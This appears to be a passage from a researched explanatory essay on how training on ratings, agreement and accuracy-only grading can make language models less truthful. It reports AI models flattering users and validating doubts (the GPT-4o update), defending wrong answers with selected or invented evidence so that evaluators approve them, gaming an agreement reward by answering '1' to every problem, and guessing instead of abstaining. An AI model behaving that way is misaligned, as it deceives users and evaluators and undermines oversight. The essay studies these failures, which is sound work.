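*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits this explanation with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. It covers Anthropic's data, the Community Alignment dataset, and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding a model for agreeing with a user who is right doesn't make it less accurate, so the average overstates the pressure towards falsehood.

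The effect of training on sycophancy is also hard to measure. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes after the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this count depends both on how far the objection moves the model and on how strongly the model favored its original answer. Post-training changes the strength of that original preference much more than it changes the effect of the objection.

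A model can change its answers less often after post-training even though users' objections influence it more. In an invented example, a model initially gives the right answer a probability of 55%, and a user's objection lowers it to 31%, so the model switches. After post-training, the probability starts at 90% and the objection lowers it to 67%, so the model keeps its answer. The objection's effect is one and a half times as large as before on the log-odds scale, where equal steps mean equal changes in evidence.

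People seem to enjoy agreement. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm the point of view of someone asking for advice. Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when these gave bad advice. The study concerned personal disputes, which often have no checkable answer, so it is better evidence that people want approval than that models become less factually accurate.

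### Higher approval without better answers

A rater who doesn't know the correct answer has to judge how convincing a response looks. Wen and colleagues tested what a model learns from such judgements on two tasks where they could check correctness. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, another model wrote Python programs that each had to pass an average of 34 tests. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

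For the reading task, the researchers compared a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena choices, with one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Their human evaluators checked programs in a similar way, writing 2.4 simple tests each on average. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more closely with the two-test reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

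After training, 35 people had three minutes to check each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

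Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. They approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards, and they were more often confident in these mistakes.

The trained reading model defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. This meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, since the false statements earned the model a higher reward. One detection method did no better than chance here, although it had found deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly.

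Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors, the programming reward was deliberately limited, and the models were small by current standards. But the experiment isolates the problem well, because the researchers used ordinary training methods and didn't ask either model to mislead anyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

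Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that using these clicks as a reward signal, combined with other changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The weights on reward signals matter in much the same way as those in a feed's ranking score. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.3 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total score once the weight on clicks exceeds 0.4, even if nobody decided to value flattery over honesty.

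OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that those clicks were misleading.

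OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

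OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed only the click signal and no figures for factual errors. The case is good evidence that adding user approval to the reward can go wrong in a major product, but how much it affected accuracy is unknown.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI does not name time spent in ChatGPT as a reward, but it does list "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests. A company that keeps launching whichever version people use more is selecting for usage even if no reward includes it, much as best-of-n sampling selects for a score without changing the model. How strongly this selects for usage depends on how many versions the company compares and how much weight its managers give to usage, neither of which OpenAI disclosed.

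### Training for warmth

Developers also want their assistants to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. They tested how warmth affects accuracy in five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

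The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. On questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points.

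The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

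This training used no raters or reward model, so the errors must have another source. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often also soften hard truths and avoid contradicting others, and that a model trained to write warmly learns to do the same. If so, raters who prefer warm answers could make a model less accurate even if they never prefer a false answer to a true one.

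The experiment doesn't show that this happens in commercial post-training, which can also reward accuracy. Using standing instructions to make models warm, instead of retraining them, had weaker and less consistent effects. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some factual changes could have entered the training data. The cold rewriting carried a similar risk but did no comparable damage.

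### Competing for an audience

A person who asks a chatbot a question usually cares at least somewhat whether the answer is correct, but a company writing an advertisement or a candidate writing a campaign message may care mainly about persuading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to persuade people.

Their models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, read a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about it. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the messages and chose between them. Training then made the models more likely to produce the majority's favourite. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, and it generally won over the audience more often.

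GPT-4o then compared new messages with their sources and flagged false claims. The table shows results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
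| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The audience saw the messages but not the article, so it could not penalise the change.

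The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts with false claims across 1,024 articles. That is a serious increase, but most posts still had no flagged claims. The abstract also misleadingly pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, when the first figure is Llama's and the second is Qwen's.

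El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. Training still raised win rates, but false election claims did not change on average. False claims on social media rose by 77% for Qwen with the second method and fell in the other three combinations of model and method. Misrepresentation in sales pitches increased with both audiences. The harm therefore depends a good deal on the audience and the model.

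People chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This test covered only one model and one task, and it didn't measure whether false claims made the pitches more attractive. Real customers can also look things up and punish a seller who invents details, as El and Zou acknowledge.

Measuring rare false claims is difficult too. The researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 messages for each type of claim and mostly agreed with them. But 20 messages are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent, which would be as large as most of the rates in the table.

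### Unfaithful summaries

Post-training can also lead a model to misreport a text because the text contains something false or offensive. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. They had 22 models and intermediate versions of models summarise both, and measured how much less often summaries of the contradicting version were faithful. A summary that reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.

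If a document describes a safe vaccine as dangerous and a summary reports that the document found it safe, the reader gets a true belief about the vaccine but a false one about the document. Whether this is a loss of accuracy depends on the question, but it is a wrong answer to a request for a summary.

The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was larger in larger models of the same family. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model family, released versions from several stages of training, which makes it possible to see where the gap arises. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 4.2 points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On safety-related documents, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that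 silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of this to the preference pairs, which mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as rejected. When they rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries were preferred and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap in their own smaller model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing safety data from training lowered the overall gap after DPO only slightly, from 21.8 to 20.2 points, but improved faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points.

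Tulu 3's reward model complicates the explanation. It scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety-related documents and 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion. Its preference for faithful summaries was therefore weakest where models were least faithful, but it still favored them in most pairs. Zahraei and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its training data.

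The test documents were also unusually forceful, presenting each claim as the result of a large study by several institutions. When the researchers used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models still gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time. But the models mostly weakened the claim, for example by writing that the author "alleges" something, and almost never reversed it.

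### When ratings make a model more accurate

Training on ratings has also reduced falsehoods. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on example answers and human rankings, made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. The example answers may account for some of that improvement. Sharma and colleagues also found a preference for truthful answers, so training on those choices would give a model some reward for being right. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes research on 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, but greater size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

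A simple calculation shows how the same raters could produce both effects. Suppose a true but unwelcome answer competes with a pleasing false one. Let c be the share of raters who recognise the false answer and reject it. Of the others, a share a choose the pleasing answer. The true answer then wins with probability

1 − a(1 − c)

When a is 80%, the true answer wins 68% of the time if 60% of raters recognise the error, but only 44% of the time if 30% do. It wins more than half the time only if more than 37.5% of raters recognise the error. Raters who know geography well but tax law poorly could therefore train a model to correct users' mistakes about capital cities and agree with their mistakes about tax deductions.

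If the true answer is also the more pleasing one, raters will favour it even when they can't check it. Accuracy is most at risk where users hold mistaken beliefs that raters share or can't test, and where the model has learned a style that makes errors harder to see. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training reduced the share of errors that people caught, so a reward that favours the truth at first may stop doing so. Sharma and colleagues recommended methods that go beyond unaided non-expert judgement, because better-equipped raters would raise c directly.

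## Is a stable or consistent answer more likely to be true?

When raters can't tell whether an answer is true, developers can reward stability instead, which they can measure without knowing the facts. They can reward a model for staying close to its starting version, which limits the damage from a faulty reward. They can also reward it for giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question, which serves as a sign that the model knows the answer.

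### What the KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible answers, of P × log(P/Q), where P is an answer's probability in the trained model and Q is its probability in the starting model. It is large if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

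*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the KL penalty is mainly meant to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. The answers people rate are usually similar to the starting model's, so the reward model is most reliable on answers like those. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that quality eventually fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew.

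The objective has a standard solution, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) restate in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* The best trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. The table shows how often the trained model would give the true answer.

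| β | Right 70% of the time at first, reward favours the false answer | Right 30% of the time at first, reward favours the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% |

A strong penalty protects a model's starting answers whether they are right or wrong, so it limits both the damage from a bad reward and the correction from a good one. The formula uses the starting probabilities but doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so it protects a myth the model learned in pretraining as much as a correct date. Rare answers are especially hard to promote. If the starting model gives the true answer 0.1% of the time, the same 1-point advantage raises this to only 0.7%, even with β at 0.5.

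### When staying close doesn't help

Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the goal plus an error, as in the earlier calculation about selecting posts. They prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose training raises the share of answers with a reward above t to 1/t, which adds at least 1 point to the average reward. The KL divergence from the starting model depends on how rare those answers were before training.

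| Threshold t | KL cost if their starting share was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the more extreme the answers a model uses to raise its average reward, the less KL divergence it needs for the same gain. The average can therefore be arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. If the goal itself is light-tailed, such a small change can't improve it much, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

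If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the goal value grow without bound. Accuracy has an upper limit, so this can't hold literally when the goal is accuracy. The independence condition also looks unrealistic. For example, when raters like flattery, a flattering answer can have both a large error and low accuracy.

The theorem shows that such bad models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the reward is large, training under a cap can increase it more by making rare faulty answers more extreme than by keeping ordinary answers good.

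Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for extreme texts and found little to exploit. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but the results suggest that heavy tails don't explain why quality falls in current systems. They think the cause is more likely to be dependence between the error and the goal.

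A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails. One way to get a bounded reward is to score a model's answers on whether they agree with each other, with 1 point for agreement and 0 for disagreement, but this method has a different weakness.

### Eight answers out of ten

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. If each of N answers is independently correct with probability p, the chance that most of them are correct is the sum of

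C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(N−k)

over every k above N/2, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. If p is 60%, a majority of 11 answers is correct 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If p is 40%, these figures drop to 25% and 2%.

Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is true. On questions with many possible answers, the true one can win with far less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. They often are in mathematics, where people can make many different slips. But a common misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly, so that answer can win instead.

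Suppose you ask a model ten times whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and eight answers repeat the myth that it does. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes wrong majorities that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong from those that occur because the sample happens to misrepresent the model. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because a model that favoured the right answer by 55% to 45% would give eight or more wrong answers out of ten less than 3% of the time. Asking another hundred times would probably give the same majority. Rewording the question would help only if the mistake depended on the wording, and people repeat this myth in many different words.

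### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues used disagreement as a warning sign in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Their method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

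semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten different birthdays for the same person give an entropy of 2.30, which correctly suggests that the model is guessing. The eight-to-two split on knuckles gives 0.50, and ten identical myths would give zero.

The method therefore suits errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. As Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

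### Rewarding agreement

Semantic entropy only measures agreement, but researchers have also made agreement a training objective, which would let them train models on questions nobody has answered. One version is test-time reinforcement learning, from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

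They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, separately on the questions from each of four tests, without the correct answers. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 test mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

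The gains in mathematics are large, and training on one test also improved results on the others. The small loss on GPQA-Diamond may reflect its multiple-choice format, which allows fewer different wrong answers. But five other models improved on that test by 1.2 to 4.9 points.

The method worked on AIME 2024 even though only 37% of the labels were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still right. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a problem, two of them "4" and the other eight all different. The label is "4", so the two "4"s wrongly get a reward, but the other eight answers correctly get none. In the knuckle example, by contrast, eight false answers get a reward and two true ones don't, so all ten rewards are wrong.

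The 92% figure makes the rewards sound better than they are, though. In the example with "4", 80% of the rewards are right, but the only answer training encourages is wrong.

### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same reward on the same model but trained it for longer and on larger sets of problems. Accuracy on three mathematics tests outside the training data peaked at about twice that of the starting model. With two of the training sets, peak accuracy matched that from training on the correct answers.

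With the third, a collection of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the agreement reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model was writing incoherent text and giving the final answer "1" to every problem, which maximises the reward because its answers always match.

The training included a KL penalty, and the KL divergence rose sharply during the collapse. But β was only 0.001, so under the objective above, increasing the average reward from 0.6 to 1 would outweigh the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 400. He and colleagues later varied the strength of the penalty and other settings. Nearly all of their runs still got worse eventually, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

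*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on majority agreement that answered "0" to two science questions, one about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, and got the full reward both times. Its reasoning contained the right answers, including 68.4 grams of sugar, so the model could still work them out, but training had taught it to report "0" instead.

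### Sharpening what the model already believes

He and colleagues prove that, if the most common answer to a question doesn't change and each update makes it more likely, its probability eventually reaches 1. If p is its probability before a round of training, the most that the round can raise it to is

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here each round's penalty is measured against the previous round's model, so it slows the change without stopping it. With β at 1, the knuckle myth could rise from 80% to 92%, then 97%, then 99%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proof that the most likely answer takes over whether or not it is true.

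In an experiment with a related reward for confidence, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

This proof doesn't fully explain the collapse. If each problem settled on its own initial majority answer, the trained model would give different answers to different problems, not "1" to all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to links between problems. An update that makes "1" more likely on one problem also makes it slightly more likely on others, where it can then start to win votes. This effect generally grows with the number of training problems, which fits the results from He and colleagues. Their training remained stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed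 on 512 or more. The gains on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, therefore don't show that the method would work on a large collection.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems kept accuracy from falling during their experiments. Taking all the labels from the starting model also prevented a drop, because growing agreement among the trained model's answers could no longer change the labels. However, any misconceptions in those labels would remain. The researchers could also stop training when accuracy peaked, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak.

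### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening alone can't explain all the early gains. After Zuo et al. trained a model, its single answers were right more often than its majority answers had been before training. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and its accuracy on other tests still rose.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to how training combines problems. Each update adds up the changes from a batch of problems, and in a typical batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of right labels add up because they share a direction. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made the right answer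 more likely on 82% of those problems.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards. Reversing up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of the update. When they reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the errors no longer cancelled out and the update went in the wrong direction.

The paper concludes that majority labels should fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. This prediction is plausible but still needs a direct test, because the experiments used only mathematics problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Myths about knuckles, mirrors and vaccines probably push a model in a common direction, such as toward preferring what people often repeat over what reference works say, though they could also push it in unrelated directions.

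### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is good evidence that they are correct when a model that didn't know the answer would probably have given several different ones. This is usually true of a long calculation or an obscure person's birthday, but not of a popular myth, a yes-or-no question or an outdated fact that appears often in the training text.

Agreement among a model's answers also stops being evidence that they are right once training has made them agree on every question. Suppose a model's sampled answers agree strongly on 40 of 100 questions, and it is right on 36 of those but only 18 of the other 60. Its accuracy is 54% overall but 90% where agreement is strong. Training for agreement might raise overall accuracy to 60% but make the answers unanimous on all 100 questions. Semantic entropy would then be zero for every question, and nobody could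 use agreement to tell the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones.

After Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the AIME 2024 questions, its repeated attempts at nearly every question agreed on a single answer, even though the model hadn't collapsed. Zuo and colleagues' version of the same model still got about 60% of that test wrong, so a unanimous answer could easily be false. Developers can keep agreement informative by measuring it in a model that nobody has trained to agree, but they need questions with known answers to learn how often that model's confident majority answers are wrong.

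## Why does grading by right answers alone teach a model to guess?

The accuracy rate is the share of questions with known answers that a model answers correctly. As an objective, it has a flaw: a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". This is easy to overlook because developers are checking the model against the facts.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and both know the same 60 answers. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the other says "I don't know" to all 40.

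| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

The guessing model scores higher, although it knows no more than the cautious one. It also gives 30 false answers out of 100, and a user can't tell which ones are false. A developer who selects models by accuracy rate would choose the guessing model.

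Kalai and colleagues prove that the same incentive exists on any test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. On such a test, an answer's expected score equals its chance of being right. At least one plausible answer has a chance above zero, and "I don't know" always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. For example, a randomly guessed birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is still higher than the score for abstaining.

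### How leading tests award marks

The proof matters in practice only if developers care about tests of this kind. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones in June 2025. They chose tests from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that collect existing tests. They also added SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

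| How the test awards marks | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Comparison with a known answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), HLE | None |
| Automatic checks of instructions or code | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Ten-point rating by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour a guess. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Several of the ten tests are also graded by language models, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, and this further rewards bluffing.

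*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in four older tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. The incentive to guess is clearest in multiple choice, where a model with no knowledge would average 25% on four-option questions by guessing at random.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a few tests that reward abstention have little influence when most of the prominent ones reward guessing. BBQ, a test of social bias, is one that rewards abstention. One of its questions is who probably planted a bomb, and because the text gives no way to know, the correct option is that nobody can tell.

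### From marks to models

Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model and between training methods. A test can therefore make models guess more even if no training run uses it as a reward.

Kalai and colleagues show what such a choice would look like with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
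| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the newer model, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a similar contrast in the company's own tests, where o4-mini got 24% of answers right and 75% wrong, while the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong.

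OpenAI released the newer model anyway, so developers don't go by accuracy alone. The evidence that grading causes guessing is indirect. The proof shows what would maximise the score, and the comparison shows that the less reliable model can score higher in practice, but neither measures how much the incentive has influenced developers.

Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that "hallucination" is a misleading word for this behaviour. At school, Alexander filled in "C" on multiple-choice questions he couldn't answer. He didn't write "John Smith" when a question asked for a name, though it had perhaps one chance in 10,000 of being right, because that would have been embarrassing. AI systems, he writes, have no shame, and their training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones. He therefore finds it more interesting that they ever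 abstain, which he attributes to the training companies give them after pretraining.

Alexander's account fits the invented birthdays well. He considered calling them lies, because researchers have seen features related to deception become active in models during hallucinations. He settled on "guesses" because the model has no better answer to conceal. His description of the incentive is right for tests that count only correct answers, but less accurate for pretraining, where the loss penalises a confident wrong prediction more than a hesitant one. His account also doesn't cover cases where models repeat popular myths from their training text.

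### Making errors cost something

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the test therefore needs a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, though the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints it as 2. The table rescores the two models from the 100-question test.

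| Threshold t | Penalty | Guessing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

The models tie at a threshold of 0.25 because exactly a quarter of the guesses were right. The rule favors skipping a question only when the chance of being right is below the threshold. If the cautious model had a 90% chance of being right on each of 10 questions it skipped, answering them would add 9 − 3 = 6 points on average at t = 0.75.

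Other scoring rules can create the same incentive. A test can give t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the cautious model gets 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 90 and the guessing model gets 70. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − t. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

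*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also notes that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to guesses that are right a quarter of the time will keep guessing and lose points.

### Stating the threshold in the question

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates in those exams know about the penalty, but language model tests that penalize errors have usually done so without stating it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, in which each question states how the test scores errors and abstentions.

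Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. It should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.75. If the question doesn't state the threshold, the model has to guess it, and the ranking partly measures how well the model's usual level of caution matches the hidden penalty for wrong answers. When the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer if the chance of being right exceeds it.

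An open rubric also makes the ordinary accuracy rate fairer, because evaluators can tell models to always give their best guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. When Kalai and colleagues gave this instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, passing o4-mini's 20.2%.

Judging by these figures, GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test but gained only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming its other answers stayed the same. When it could choose what to answer, 43% of its answers were right. *I-CALM* (2026) tests this more directly by asking a model for its best guess after every abstention, since a model can reduce its false answers simply by refusing more often.

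Kalai and colleagues also tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and the method replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two answers were inconsistent. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average score without and with the method.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
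|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
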